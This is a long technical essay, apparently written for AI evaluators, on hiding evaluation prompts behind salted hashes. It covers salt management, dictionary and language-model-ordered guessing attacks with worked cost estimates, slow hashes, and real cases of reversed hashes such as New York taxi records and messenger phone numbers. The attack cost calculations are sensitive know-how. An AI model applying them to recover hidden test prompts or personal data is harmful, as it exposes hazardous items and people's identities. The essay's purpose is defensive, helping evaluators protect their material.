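The owner should generate private salts with a cryptographic random generator, which every major operating system provides. An owner who does not want to store thousands of salts can derive them all from one master secret, as the NoCherry software does. One way is to compute HMAC(*master secret*, *item number*) for each item. Opening an item then reveals its salt, but nobody can use that salt to work out the master secret or the other salts. Adding 1 to the previous salt would not be safe, because opening a single item would reveal every other salt. A leak of the master secret exposes every item, however the salts are derived from it.

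When a secret key is used with stored passwords, NIST requires the key to be stored separately from the hashes and recommends protected hardware. NIST says guessing attacks on the hashes are impractical as long as the key stays secret. Evaluators need the same separation, particularly between the salts and the files they intend to publish. They could easily leave a salt in a script that generates the public list, or in an earlier version in the project's history. Some software also stores partial HMAC calculations to save time. Sönmez Turan and Brandão require these to stay secret too, since anyone who has them can compute hashes without the key.

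Keeping the salts away from the prompts matters less. A thief who has the prompts no longer needs to guess them.

If the owner gives a vetted checker one salt for a whole set, the checker can test guesses about every item, including those they have no reason to examine, and can pass the salt on. If each item has its own salt, the owner can give each checker only the salts for the items under review. The owner can also keep the salts on a server and let checkers submit their texts to it. The server could allow each checker 100 guesses a day, whereas someone with the salt could make billions a second. *Privacy-Preserving Script Sharing in GUI-based Programming-by-Demonstration Systems (2020)* describes PINALITE, a system for sharing scripts that operate apps. PINALITE replaces personal details in the scripts with hashes, and a server computes the salted hashes to prevent dictionary attacks.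 PINALITE hashes each detail first and then hashes the result with the salt. An owner who used the same order could accept a hash from the checker instead of the text, although the server's operator could still test guesses against that hash.

If the owner loses a private salt, nobody can check the hash again. Even with the prompt, the owner would face the same search for the salt as an attacker who had guessed the prompt correctly, and a 128-bit salt makes that search infeasible. The owner also can't open the commitment, so the item would fail an audit. The owner therefore needs backups, even though each copy is another chance of a leak. Under the IETF's standard, an organisation that issues a credential should not keep the facts and salts afterwards, because the holder already has them. Usually nobody else holds an evaluator's salts, so the evaluator must keep them for as long as the hashes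 may need to be checked.

Once the hashes are public, a leak of the salt cannot be undone. The owner can publish a new list with a new salt, but anyone who saved the old list can keep testing guesses against it with the leaked salt. Wang warns of the same problem with wallet backups. Users can change their passphrase, but the old backup stays on a permanent storage network and still opens with the old passphrase. Wang's remedy is to create a new wallet secret and move the assets. An evaluator can write new prompts for future tests, but the old ones remain just as hazardous if someone confirms them. Using a different salt for each release at least means that one leaked salt exposes only that release to guessing.

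Publishing a second, weaker hash of the same item has a similar effect to a leak. In Wang's design, an attacker can test passphrases against either the registry entry or the backup, so the attack takes only as much computation as the easier test requires. If an evaluator publishes a plain SHA-256 hash of a prompt in one paper and an HMAC of it in another, attackers can test their guesses against the plain hash and ignore the HMAC.

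### Public checking and guessable text

If any reader who has a prompt can confirm that it matches the hash, an attacker can run the same calculation on a list of guesses until one matches. This would be true of any public check that people can repeat freely, however good the hash function. An owner therefore cannot let the public verify guessable text and also protect it from guessing.

Bricman accepts this limit in his scheme for hashing answers, where the salts are public. He advises evaluators to choose questions whose answers are "obscure, yet unambiguous". An obscure answer or a long prompt with unusual wording can be safe with a public salt because an attacker is unlikely to have it on a list of guesses.

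If an attacker could plausibly guess a prompt, the owner has to restrict checking to people who hold the salt. Sönmez Turan and Brandão point out that the assurance from a shared secret key does not transfer to third parties. A checker can tell the public that a prompt matched its hash but cannot prove it without revealing the prompt and the salt. If each item has its own salt, the owner can reveal some harmless items and their salts so that anyone can check them. For the hazardous items, outsiders have to take the checkers' word, as they would in an audit by authorized reviewers.

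## How hard is it to recover a prompt by guessing?

When the salt is public or has leaked, the safety of a hidden prompt depends on how hard its wording is to guess. It takes an attacker seconds to recover a prompt copied from a public benchmark, but an original paragraph on an unknown subject is practically impossible to recover. Many evaluation prompts fall between these extremes.

In a dictionary attack, a program hashes each prompt on a list of guesses with an item's salt and checks whether the result matches the item's hash. Success depends on how good the list is and how fast the program can work through it.

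### Guessing does not require breaking SHA-256

An attacker who could run SHA-256 backwards would not need a list of guesses, but nobody is close to doing this. SHA-256 mixes each block of input in 64 steps, and cryptographers measure progress by attacking versions with fewer steps. Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) extended theoretical preimage attacks, which find an input for a given hash, from 45 steps to 47 in *Dual-Syncopation Meet-in-the-Middle Attacks*.

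Collision attacks are another indication of how well SHA-256 resists attack, although they would not reveal a hidden text. *The First Practical Collision for 31-Step SHA-256* describes a collision that took 1.2 hours to find with 64 processor threads. In *Pushing Collision Attacks on SHA-2 to 39 Steps*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) estimate that a collision would take about 2⁵⁸ operations at 36 steps, which is feasible, and an infeasible 2¹⁰⁴ or so at 38 steps.

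Recent news has raised doubts about other parts of cryptography. On 2 December 2026, US agencies warned that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", but saw no immediate and widespread threat (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Neither the companies nor NIST has named the affected algorithms (Soghoian, 2026, *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*).

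The public clues suggest that the problem is with elliptic curves, a kind of mathematics that computers use to exchange keys and sign messages. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, quotes examples of algorithms that the US National Security Agency (NSA) told operators to look for. All of them are public-key methods rather than hash functions, and Valsorda infers that the problem is with 256-bit elliptic curves. SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026) also takes the advisory to mean that some elliptic curves are no longer strong enough.

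Indirect evidence also suggests that SHA-256 is unaffected. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement on 5 December that the weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. One of these standards, the signature scheme SLH-DSA, relies only on a hash function, which can be SHA-256. A practical way to invert SHA-256 would probably break that version of the scheme. NIST (2026) also said on 3 December that it remained confident in these standards, but it was apparently referring to Anthropic's published research, not the undisclosed findings.

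A Chinese news report by 南 (2026), *AI破解加密传言反转，但OpenAI模型仅用五小时完成高难度网攻测试*, quotes an executive at the security company Tenable who knew of no public evidence that AI can speed up a brute-force search against SHA-256. He estimated that a quantum computer making a trillion attempts a second would need about 800 million times the age of the universe to find a file with a given hash. This estimate is for a blind search, not for testing a list of likely prompts.

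### How fast an attacker can test guesses

People who recover lost passwords, or steal other people's, often use Hashcat, a program that runs on graphics cards. *ASUS TUF Gaming Edition RTX 4090*, a set of Hashcat test results for a gaming card, gives a speed of 22.1 billion SHA-256 hashes a second. The card's successor, the RTX 5090, reaches about 27 billion. In 2013, Blocki and colleagues put the speed of a modern card at about 250 million, so speeds have risen roughly a hundredfold in 13 years.

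Access to an AI data centre would help less than one might expect. Tom's Hardware's *Tests show $30,000 AI GPUs are terrible password crackers* reports that the RTX 5090 outperformed two data-centre chips, Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI300X, in password-cracking tests that included SHA-256.

At a round 20 billion hashes a second, testing ten million candidates against 500 separately salted items takes

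10,000,000 × 500 / 20,000,000,000 = 0.25 seconds.

This estimate slightly favors the attacker. Hashcat's speeds are for password-length inputs, which fit in one 64-byte SHA-256 block. A 200-character prompt with a 32-byte salt fills about four blocks, so the same attack would take about a second. Reading ten million such prompts (about 2 GB) from a disk could also take longer than hashing them. The times below use the round figure, so they may be several times too short for prompts of a few hundred characters. This error rarely matters because the times range from microseconds to trillions of years.

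### Prompts copied from public benchmarks

A list of ten million candidates could hold every question from 1,000 benchmarks with 10,000 questions each. If an evaluator copied a prompt unchanged from any of them, an attacker with this list would find it within a second.

The main obstacle is matching the hidden item byte for byte, because it might include the answer options, a system prompt or an extra line break that the attacker's copy lacks. But the attacker can try different formats, and testing 100 of them for every candidate raises the time from a quarter of a second to 25 seconds.

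The evaluator can run the same attack before publishing. If an item's hash matches that of a public prompt, the hash will not hide the item. The evaluator can then give the item a private salt, replace its hash with a random identifier, or accept that outsiders will learn which public prompt it was.

### Prompts filled in from a template

Evaluators often generate prompts by putting different words into the same sentence. A harmless template might be "Write a [tone] recipe for [dish] that avoids [ingredient] and serves [number]." If the gaps have *n*₁, *n*₂, *n*₃ and *n*₄ possible fillings, the number of prompts is

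*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ × *n*₃ × *n*₄.

A template with 20 tones, 5,000 dishes, 1,000 ingredients and 12 serving sizes can produce 1.2 billion prompts. An attacker who knows the template and the lists can test all of them against 500 separately salted items in 30 seconds. A typical prompt, such as "Write a cheerful recipe for leek soup that avoids cream and serves 4.", has about 70 characters, but most of them are the same in every prompt and don't make it harder to guess.

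If the attacker does not know the template but can write 1,000 plausible versions of it, the search takes just over eight hours. The first match reveals the template for the whole set, so the attacker can drop the other 999 versions and recover the remaining prompts in under a minute. Prompts that share a template are therefore easier to recover than each one appears to be on its own, even if each has its own salt.

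More gaps make a prompt harder to guess, as long as the fillings are hard to predict and do not depend on one another. Four gaps with 10,000 equally likely fillings each would give 10¹⁶ prompts, and testing them all against one item would take almost six days. But if the evaluator pairs each dish with a sensible ingredient, an attacker can skip most of the combinations.

### Public prompts with a few words changed

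Some evaluators take a public prompt and change a few words to keep it out of a model's training data. The original is then a good starting point for an attacker. Suppose a prompt has 20 words, each with ten plausible replacements. The number of versions with exactly *k* words replaced is

C(20, *k*) × 10^*k*,

where C(20, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* words out of 20. The table shows how long a search would take for an attacker who has 10,000 possible originals and 500 separately salted items, and for one who knows which original a particular item came from.

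| Words replaced | Versions of one prompt | Time for 10,000 originals and 500 items | Time for one known original and one item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19,000 | 5 seconds | 1 microsecond |
| 4 | 48 million | 3.4 hours | 2 milliseconds |
| 6 | 39 billion | 112 days | 2 seconds |
| 8 | 13 trillion | 100 years | 10 minutes |
| 10 | 1.8 quadrillion | 15,000 years | 26 hours |

Replacing two words in a public prompt therefore gives almost no protection. Replacing half the words protects the prompt fairly well, but only if the attacker doesn't know where it came from.

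The calculation assumes that every replacement the evaluator chose is among the attacker's ten candidates. If each has an 80% chance of being included, the attacker would find only about 41% of prompts with four replaced words. An evaluator might also insert a clause or reorder the sentence, which adds more versions to try. But people's edits are rarely random, so an attacker would try changing a name, a number or the spelling first, and would often succeed long before the end of the list.

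Shortened hashes make the attacker's task harder because wrong guesses can match them by accident. The search for four replaced words involves 240 trillion hashes. If the evaluator published only 32 bits of each hash, about 56,000 wrong candidates would match. All of them would be small variations on real prompts, so the attacker could not easily tell which matches were genuine.

### Original text and its entropy

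With original text there is no ready-made list, so its safety depends on how many other texts the attacker would try before reaching it. Suppose the attacker ranks all possible texts from most to least likely, and text number *i* has probability *pᵢ*. Cryptographers then use three measures:

- **Entropy**, *H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*, is the average amount of information in a text, in bits.
- **Min-entropy**, *H*∞ = −log₂ *p*₁, depends only on the most likely text.
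- **The expected number of guesses**, *G* = Σ *i* × *pᵢ*, is the average number of attempts an attacker needs when trying the texts in order.

If a million texts are equally likely, the entropy and the min-entropy are both about 20 bits, and the attacker needs about 500,000 guesses on average. When the probabilities are unequal, these measures can differ greatly.

For example, suppose an evaluator tosses a coin and hides a famous question if it lands heads, or one of 2¹⁰⁰ equally likely texts if it lands tails. The entropy is 51 bits, and the expected number of guesses is about 2⁹⁸, which would take a graphics card around 500 billion years. But an attacker who tries the famous question first will be right half the time. Only the min-entropy, which is one bit, reflects this risk.

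As with the passphrases in Wang's wallet design, an attacker's chance of success after *q* guesses is at most *q*/2^*H*∞.

The same problem affects averages over a whole set. Suppose 475 of 500 items are original texts with 120 bits of entropy each. The evaluator copied the other 25 from a public list of ten million, so they have about 23 bits each. The average is 115 bits, but an attacker would recover all 25 copied items in under a second. An evaluator should therefore look for the most predictable items and decide about those separately.

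### How much information is in an English sentence?

An attacker can exploit the predictability of English instead of trying every string of letters, which would be impractical even for a short sentence. A random string drawn from 26 letters and a space has about 4.75 bits per character. English has far fewer, because a *q* is nearly always followed by a *u*, and the start of a common phrase makes the rest easy to guess. In 1951 the mathematician Claude Shannon had people guess the next letter of a passage from the letters before it, and estimated from their results that English has between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter.

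Small differences in this estimate greatly change how long the search takes. The table shows how long a graphics card would take to test 2^*b* guesses against one item, where *b* is the number of characters times the bits per character.

| Length of text | 0.6 bits per character | 1 bit per character | 1.3 bits per character |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 characters | 1 millisecond | 55 seconds | 2.6 days |
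| 80 characters | 3.9 hours | 1.9 million years | 32 trillion years |
| 120 characters | 7,500 years | 2 × 10¹⁸ years | 1.4 × 10²⁹ years |

So an original question of 120 characters looks safe at any of Shannon's rates, but one of 40 characters does not. These estimates are rough because the rates are averages over ordinary writing, and some sentences are much more predictable than others. Shannon's guessers could also see up to 100 earlier letters, while someone guessing the start of a prompt has no earlier text. But an attacker may know the subject of the evaluation, the style of its other questions and the kind of answer required, all of which reduce the number of plausible texts.

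The table also assumes that the attacker can produce the guesses in the right order. Until recently, nobody could do this well for whole sentences.

### Language models can put guesses in order

A language model predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, giving a probability for every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of a prompt's tokens gives the model's probability for the whole prompt, *p*.

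Since the probabilities of all texts add up to 1, no more than 1/*p* texts can be at least as likely as this one, so an attacker who tries texts from most to least likely reaches it within 1/*p* guesses. For example, "How long should I boil an egg?" has about eight tokens. If the model gave each token a probability of 1/8, *p* would be 1/2²⁴. The attacker would need at most 17 million guesses, which take less than a millisecond to hash.

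Bricman calls this approach "likelihood prioritization" and describes it for hidden answers. An attacker sorts a dictionary of possible answers by the likelihood a model assigns to each. A model that usually gets a question wrong on its first attempt may still produce the right answer within its first hundred. In his scheme, only salting and slow hashing hinder the attack, and they increase the computation needed to test guesses without making the answer less likely.

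For whole prompts, producing the guesses takes much longer than testing them. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* assumes that a data-centre chip generates about 2,000 tokens a second. At that rate, a language model would write 100 20-token prompts a second and take 28 hours to write ten million. A graphics card could then hash the list for one item in half a millisecond. But the attacker has to write the list only once and can reuse it for every item in the set and for the next release. An attacker could also have the model write a few thousand sentence patterns and lists of words to fill them, then use a simple program to combine these as fast as the card can hash the results.

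Prompts written by a language model may be especially easy to guess. If an evaluator asked a popular model for "50 difficult questions about baking" and used the replies unchanged, an attacker could give the same model the same request. If the model was set to choose the most likely token every time, the attacker might get exactly the same questions. Those questions could be among the attacker's first guesses even if nobody had written them before.

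Evaluators can also do this calculation by giving a strong model a description of the project, as an attacker might, and computing the probability the model assigns to each hidden prompt. A prompt with a probability of 1/2³⁰ is clearly unsafe, since an attacker with the same model would need no more than about a billion guesses. A very low probability is less conclusive, because another model or a better description might make the prompt much easier to guess.

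### When the attacker knows most of the text

Length protects a prompt only if the attacker doesn't know the text that makes it long. Suppose a 400-character prompt is public except for one word, which could be any of 50,000. The attacker needs at most 50,000 guesses, just as if the prompt consisted of that word alone. If *M* is the whole text and *K* the part the attacker knows, the remaining entropy is

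*H*(*M* | *K*) = *H*(*M*) − *H*(*K*).

Two unknown words have 2.5 billion possible combinations, which take an eighth of a second to try. Three words take up to 1.7 hours, and four take up to ten years if the attacker has no idea which words go together. A language model given the rest of the prompt would usually shorten this considerably. Known text before the gap adds little hashing time, because the attacker can hash it once, save SHA-256's internal state, and continue from there for each guess.

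Cryptographers have analysed the same problem in file storage. A storage company can save space by keeping only one copy of a file that many customers upload, but this is difficult if each customer encrypts the file with a different key. One solution is to compute the key from the file itself, so identical files produce identical encrypted copies. Bellare, Keelveedhi and Ristenpart named this method and formally defined its security in *Message-Locked Encryption and Secure Deduplication* (2013).

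Encrypting a file with a key derived from the file itself has the same weakness as a hash with a public salt. Anyone who guesses the file can compute the key, encrypt the guess and compare the result with the stored copy. If there are only *s* possible files, an attacker can find the right one in at most about *s* attempts, however strong the encryption. Bellare and colleagues therefore promise privacy only for unpredictable files, meaning those for which even the best single guess is very unlikely to be right. Their definition also takes into account whatever else the attacker knows, so a contract thousands of words long would be predictable if only one price in it were unknown.

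Evaluators can create this situation by accident. If a paper prints a prompt with one sensitive word blacked out and gives the hash of the full version, a reader can find the word by trying about 50,000 candidates. Publishing the hash without the redacted prompt would be much safer.

### How many words could specialised hardware recover?

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* includes a rare estimate of how much ordinary text an attacker could recover by brute force. A data centre operator might worry that inspectors could use the hashes to work out what the models had written.

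Short pieces of output would be very easy to recover. In the standard format discussed in the paper, each token is surrounded by about 200 characters of fixed or predictable text. If the system hashed every token separately, an inspector who knew the surrounding text would need to try only the 200,000 or so tokens in the model's vocabulary. An unpredictable detail, such as a timestamp, would block the attack if the inspector didn't know it, because it would act like a private salt.

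For longer pieces, the paper assumes a chip that computes 200 trillion hashes a second, a speed taken from Bitcoin mining. In a month this comes to

200 × 10¹² × 2.6 million seconds ≈ 5.2 × 10²⁰ hashes.

If any token could follow any other, *n* tokens would give 200,000^*n* combinations, and a month of hashing on one chip would cover sequences of up to 3.9 tokens. A thousand chips would raise this only to 4.5. Meaningful text is easier to guess because most tokens make no sense in most places. If the attacker needs to consider only the 1,000 likeliest tokens at each point, the limit rises to about seven. The paper concludes that one chip could recover any meaningful sequence of fewer than seven tokens within a month, and suggests putting at least ten tokens in each hashed piece.

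The hardware in this estimate could not carry out the attack. A Bitcoin chip changes a few bytes of an 80-byte block header, hashes it twice, and looks for results below a certain value. It can't take a list of sentences or compare the results with a chosen hash. The speed is also typical of a whole mining machine with hundreds of chips. The paper acknowledges part of the problem when it describes the Bitcoin figure as an upper bound and says that an attacker would need a custom chip, which would probably be 10 to 100 times slower on longer inputs.

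The conclusion still holds after this correction. Six tokens with 1,000 options each give 10¹⁸ combinations, and even a chip 100 times slower could test 5.2 × 10¹⁸ in a month. The attacker doesn't need a custom chip either. One ordinary graphics card could test every combination of five tokens in 14 hours, and 20 cards could test every combination of six in about a month.

The guessing strategy is the weaker part of the estimate. It treats the 1,000 options at each point as equally likely, or about ten bits per token. English averages only about four bits per token, assuming one bit per character and roughly four characters per token. The assumed hardware could compute 2⁶⁹ hashes in a month, enough to cover about 17 tokens of average English if the attacker could generate guesses in perfect order, from most to least likely. No language model could produce guesses that fast, but ten tokens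 is a modest safety margin for text that an attacker can partly predict.

### How much slow hashes help

Evaluators can also slow down each guess by using a hash such as bcrypt or Argon2, which repeats its calculations many times. Argon2 also needs a lot of memory. *RTX 5090 Bcrypt speeds* (maxdha, 2025), a post about cracking a bcrypt hash, reports about 9,900 guesses a second per card with 1,024 rounds, almost three million times slower than SHA-256 on the same model of card. At that rate, one card would take nearly six days to try ten million guesses against each of 500 items, instead of a fraction of a second with SHA-256.

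Bcrypt is a poor choice for prompts, however, because it uses only the first 72 bytes, while Argon2 hashes the whole text. Two long prompts that share those 72 bytes would have the same bcrypt hash under the same salt, and an attacker would need to guess only those bytes.

Bricman proposes a much slower setting of Argon2, with 128 passes over 100 MiB of memory. He says each hash takes around a minute on one core of a consumer processor. The memory requirement also makes graphics cards less useful, since a card with 32 GB has room for only about 300 guesses at once. At Bricman's speed, ten million guesses take 19 core-years, or about 17 hours on 10,000 cores. If renting a core costs three cents an hour, that is about $5,000 per item.

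The next table applies this to the earlier examples, for one item with its own salt:

| Hidden prompt | Guesses to cover every candidate | SHA-256, one graphics card | Argon2, 10,000 cores |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of ten million public prompts | 10 million | 0.5 milliseconds | 17 hours |
| One of 10,000 public prompts, two words replaced | 190 million | 10 milliseconds | 13 days |
| The recipe template | 1.2 billion | 60 milliseconds | 83 days |
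| One of 10,000 public prompts, four words replaced | 480 billion | 24 seconds | 92 years |
| 80 characters of original English, at 1 bit each | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 1.9 million years | 230 trillion years |

A slow hash makes the biggest difference for prompts in the middle of the table. Long original prompts are already too hard to guess without one. If an attacker suspects that an item comes from a particular benchmark of 10,000 questions, testing them all would take only one minute on the same 10,000 cores, even with a slow hash.

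Honest users have to do the same work as attackers to compute each hash. Blocki and colleagues point out that if a company makes a million guesses cost an attacker $1,000, a million logins will cost the company at least as much. The burden is smaller for evaluators than for websites because evaluators need few hashes. Preparing 500 items would take about eight core-hours, and a checker who has one prompt and knows its item number needs a minute. But if another laboratory wanted to check 1,000 prompts for overlap with 500 separately salted items, it would have to compute 500,000 hashes, which would take one core almost a year.

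The evaluator also has to choose a setting that will still be slow enough years later, because anyone can save the published hashes and wait. If computers became a hundred times faster at Argon2, as graphics cards did at SHA-256 between 2013 and 2026, the 17-hour search would take ten minutes.

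## What happened when hashed data was attacked in practice?

The search times above are calculations, but people have also attacked real hashes, mostly of numbers that identify a person, a phone or a car. They often recovered all the original data because they could list every possible input.

### New York's taxi records

In 2014 Chris Whong obtained New York City's taxi records through a freedom-of-information request and put them online. The records covered more than 173 million trips, with the time and place of each pickup and drop-off. The city's taxi commission had replaced each driver's licence number and each taxi's medallion number (the number on its roof) with a hash to hide who had driven. It used MD5, an older hash function than SHA-256, without a salt.

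One driver seemed to have done an incredible amount of business. Pandurangan (2014), in *On Taxis and Rainbows*, recognised that driver's code as the MD5 hash of the single character "0":

`cfcd208495d565ef66e7dff9f98764da`

The busy driver was a data error, but the match also revealed the hashing method. Pandurangan counted about three million possible licence numbers, which have six digits, or seven starting with a 5. Medallion numbers follow a few patterns, such as 5X55, which allow about 19 million more. He hashed all 22 million in less than two minutes. Using about ten computers, he then replaced the hashes with the original numbers throughout the records in less than an hour. Public lists connect licence numbers to names, so anyone could then have calculated a driver's income or inferred where the driver lived.

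Schneier (2014), in *Risks of Not Understanding a One-Way Function*, blamed the city for leaving out a salt of long random strings. A salt would have helped only if the city had kept it secret. With one public salt for the whole release, the attack would have taken another two minutes. A different salt for every trip would have slowed the attack, but it would also have given the same driver a new code each time, so researchers could not have followed one taxi through the data. Pandurangan suggested two better methods, which were to replace each number with the same random value throughout or to encrypt the numbers with a secret key.

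An evaluator could reveal the method by a similar accident. If a script hashes a missing prompt without a salt, the published list will contain the SHA-256 hash of an empty text, which many programmers know by sight:

`e3b0c44298fc1c149afbf4c8996fb92427ae41e4649b934ca495991b7852b855`

### Phone numbers

Messaging apps often check which of a user's contacts also use the service. Some apps upload hashes of the contacts' phone numbers, so that the company supposedly cannot read them. In *All the Numbers are US* (2021), Hagen, Weinert and colleagues tested this protection by attacking unsalted SHA-1 hashes, the kind the messenger Signal used at the time.

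The researchers first shortened the list of guesses. International numbering plans allow about 52 trillion phone numbers, of which 758 billion are mobile. Google's software for checking phone numbers ruled out more than half of the mobile numbers. The researchers then tested each remaining prefix on WhatsApp's registration service, which left 118 billion numbers.

They compared three ways to reverse the hashes, and repeated the tests with SHA-256 in a longer version of the study, *Contact Discovery in Mobile Messengers* (2022):

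| Method | 2021, SHA-1 | 2022, SHA-256 |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up hashes in a table held in memory | 0.1 milliseconds per hash | 0.14 milliseconds per hash |
| Searching all 118 billion numbers with graphics cards, for 10,000 hashes at once | 15.3 hours | 2 minutes 14 seconds |
| Looking up hashes in a rainbow table | 52 milliseconds per hash | 41 milliseconds per hash |

The first method is the fastest but needs the most memory. The researchers' computers could hold only 7% of the numbers in 2021 and 3% in 2022, and a full table for SHA-256 would need about 10 terabytes.

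Real attacks can run far slower than a graphics card's rated speed. At their rated speed, the two cards in the 2021 test would have finished in 13 seconds, but they took 15.3 hours because Hashcat, the password-cracking program, spent most of the time handing out work in small batches. In 2022 the researchers switched to another program, John the Ripper, and a single gaming card reached about 30% of its rated speed. An attacker using inefficient software may therefore need thousands of times longer than at the rated speed, but better software removes most of that delay. The choice of hash function mattered much less. On the same card, the search took 37 seconds with SHA-1 and 134 seconds with SHA-256.

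A rainbow table saves space by storing only the first and last numbers of long chains. To build a chain, the attacker hashes a phone number, turns the hash into another valid phone number by a fixed rule, hashes that one, and so on for 1,000 numbers. To reverse a hash, the attacker continues the chain from that hash until it reaches a stored last number, then rebuilds the chain from its start to find the phone number. Hagen and colleagues built a 30-gigabyte table for SHA-256 in about a day, and it reversed more than 99.99% of the hashes. An ordinary rainbow table for every number of 7 to 15 digits would have needed 230 terabytes and taken 26 years to build on the same system. Most of the saving came from leaving out numbers that cannot exist.

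Hagen and colleagues also found users without hashes, by querying the messengers' servers to learn which numbers belonged to members. Signal let each account check about 200,000 new numbers a day. With 100 accounts, the researchers checked all 505 million US mobile numbers in 25 days. *Hey there! You are using WhatsApp* (2025) reported similar enumeration of three billion accounts. An evaluator could keep a private salt on a server and limit each checker's guesses, but the limit would work only if the evaluator knew who the checkers were and stopped them from opening more accounts.

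Signal removed the hashing method from its Android app in September 2020 and now matches contacts inside a protected area of the server's processor. In 2022, most of the messengers that Hagen and colleagues surveyed still relied on hashing. The researchers advise against hashing phone numbers, short user names and e-mail addresses.

### Social Security numbers, e-mail addresses and the FTC

Ed Felten, then chief technologist of the US Federal Trade Commission, had already warned on the agency's blog in 2012 that hashing a Social Security number does not make it anonymous. There are only a billion nine-digit numbers, and he wrote that a laptop could hash them all "in less time than it takes you to get a cup of coffee".

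Readers then argued about salts in the comments. Felten first wrote that a salt gives a strong guarantee if it is random and secret. The security researcher Dan Kaminsky objected that a salt is normally stored openly next to the hash, so an attacker can still try all billion numbers. Felten agreed that he should not have called it a salt, and said that the number needs to be hashed with a secret that the owner protects. The word is just as ambiguous in AI evaluations, so readers of a paper that describes its identifiers only as "salted SHA-256" cannot tell whether outsiders can test guesses.

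FTC staff repeated Felten's warning in a statement of 24 July 2024, *No, hashing still doesn't make your data anonymous*, and added that his search would now take seconds. They also listed companies the agency had pursued. The law firm DLA Piper took the statement as a sign of further enforcement and advised businesses to check that their privacy policies do not call hashed data anonymous.

In one of these cases, the online counselling service BetterHelp sent Facebook the hashed e-mail addresses of people who visited or used its site. According to the FTC's complaint, BetterHelp knew that Facebook would "undo the hashing". Facebook already had its own users' addresses, so it could hash them and look for matches without guessing. It learned which of its users were seeking counselling and used this to target advertisements at them. A salt that Facebook did not know would have prevented the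 matching, but BetterHelp sent the hashes so that Facebook could match them. The FTC approved a final order against BetterHelp in July 2023.

The FTC's 2015 case against Nomi, which tracked shoppers through their phones, did not depend on anyone reversing a hash. Nomi hashed each phone's MAC address, a 48-bit number that identifies a device on a network. An attacker making 20 billion guesses a second could try every possible address in under four hours. But Nomi could recognise a returning shopper from the hash alone, because the same phone always produced the same hash. The FTC objected on similar grounds to Premom, a fertility app, and InMarket, an advertising company, over device and advertising identifiers that let companies follow people without knowing their names.

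### Pseudonymous is a weaker claim than anonymous

Data are pseudonymous if a code replaces the name and someone can still use other information to link the code to the person. They are anonymous only if this link is impossible or the chance of making it is insignificant. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers pseudonymous data about people but not anonymous data, so a company that calls its data anonymous is also claiming that the GDPR's obligations don't apply to them.

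In a 2014 opinion, Europe's data-protection authorities classed hashing as pseudonymisation, with or without a salt or key. They warned that an attacker might still recover a salted value by reasonable means. They considered a keyed hash much harder to attack without the key, but did not count it as anonymisation while the organisation kept the key.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which now issues this guidance, published separate guidelines on pseudonymisation for consultation in January 2025. According to SCL's *EDPB adopts pseudonymisation guidelines and provides guidance on cooperation with competition authorities*, the main rule is that data remain personal if the organisation or someone else can link them back to an individual. ICTRecht's *Pseudonymisation* explains that an organisation can pseudonymise the data it sends out differently from its own copy. If the recipient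 then has a breach, the data stay safe unless the key has leaked too.

Under the EDPB's newest draft, *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), whether data is anonymous depends on who has it. The draft follows a 2025 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice. If a hospital sends patient records without names to an independent research institute, for example, the records may be personal data for the hospital and anonymous for the institute. The test is whether the party holding the data could identify someone by means it is reasonably likely to use. The EDPB considers the cost, time, available technology and foreseeable advances. It warns organisations not to assume that nobody will be motivated to try, and recommends repeating the assessment periodically because identification tends to get easier.

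According to the draft, a dataset is anonymous only if every person in it is protected. Similarly, a set of hashed prompts is not safe if an attacker can guess the 25 that the evaluator copied. The draft also says that a contract forbidding identification does not count as a legal prohibition and should only add to technical protection. An evaluator who gives reviewers the salt and has them sign an agreement not to test guesses is relying on their promise, because the salt does not prevent them from testing.

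The GDPR covers personal data, but its distinction between pseudonymous and anonymous data also works for hashed items, which are better described as pseudonymous. The hash is a consistent stand-in for the text, and anyone who has the text and the salt can link the two. If the salt is public, anyone who guesses the text correctly can do this. If the salt is long, random and private, outsiders cannot, and by analogy with the EDPB's approach the items might be anonymous to them. The owner can still link the hash to the text, as can anyone who obtains a leaked salt.

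The owner could make the items anonymous to everyone only by destroying the salts and every record of which hash belongs to which prompt. Nobody could then use the hashes to check anything, so random identifiers would work just as well. A publisher who wants to keep using the hashes for checks should therefore call them pseudonymous identifiers and state who has the salts.

### Can the same attacks recover prompts?

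The attackers in the taxi and phone cases could list every possible number. These cases are not evidence that someone could recover an original paragraph, because nobody can list every possible prompt. Felten's blog post illustrates the difference. He hashed the words "my SSN" rather than his real Social Security number, so a reader who hashed all billion possible numbers would have found no match, even though the hidden text was only six characters long.

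Prompts from public benchmarks and templates are much closer to the taxi numbers in how many possibilities an attacker would have to try. A list of ten million public questions would be shorter than the 22 million codes that Pandurangan hashed. The recipe template has 1.2 billion possible prompts, which is only slightly more than the number of possible Social Security numbers and far fewer than the number of possible phone numbers.

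Taxi licence numbers and phone numbers also have few written forms. The main uncertainties were whether some licence numbers had leading zeros and whether some phone numbers started with a plus sign. An attacker trying to match a copied prompt may have to try many formats.

Passwords and e-mail addresses fall between phone numbers and original prompts in how easily they can be guessed. People make them up, so no list includes all of them, but a partial list can be enough. Facebook had only its users' addresses, and those were the people it wanted to find.

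*The Cryptographic Implications of the LinkedIn Data Breach* (2017) describes how LinkedIn hashed its users' passwords with unsalted SHA-1, which left them open to rainbow tables. A 128-bit salt for each user would have made such a table impractical to build, but a thief who also took the salts could still have tried common passwords.

Pandurangan recovered the link between 173 million trips and the taxi numbers, which were already public because every cab displays its number on its roof. The wording of an original hazardous prompt, by contrast, is itself the secret. An attacker who matches a prompt copied from a public benchmark already has the wording and learns only that the evaluator used it.

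## Can hashing hide the answers while letting anyone grade a model?

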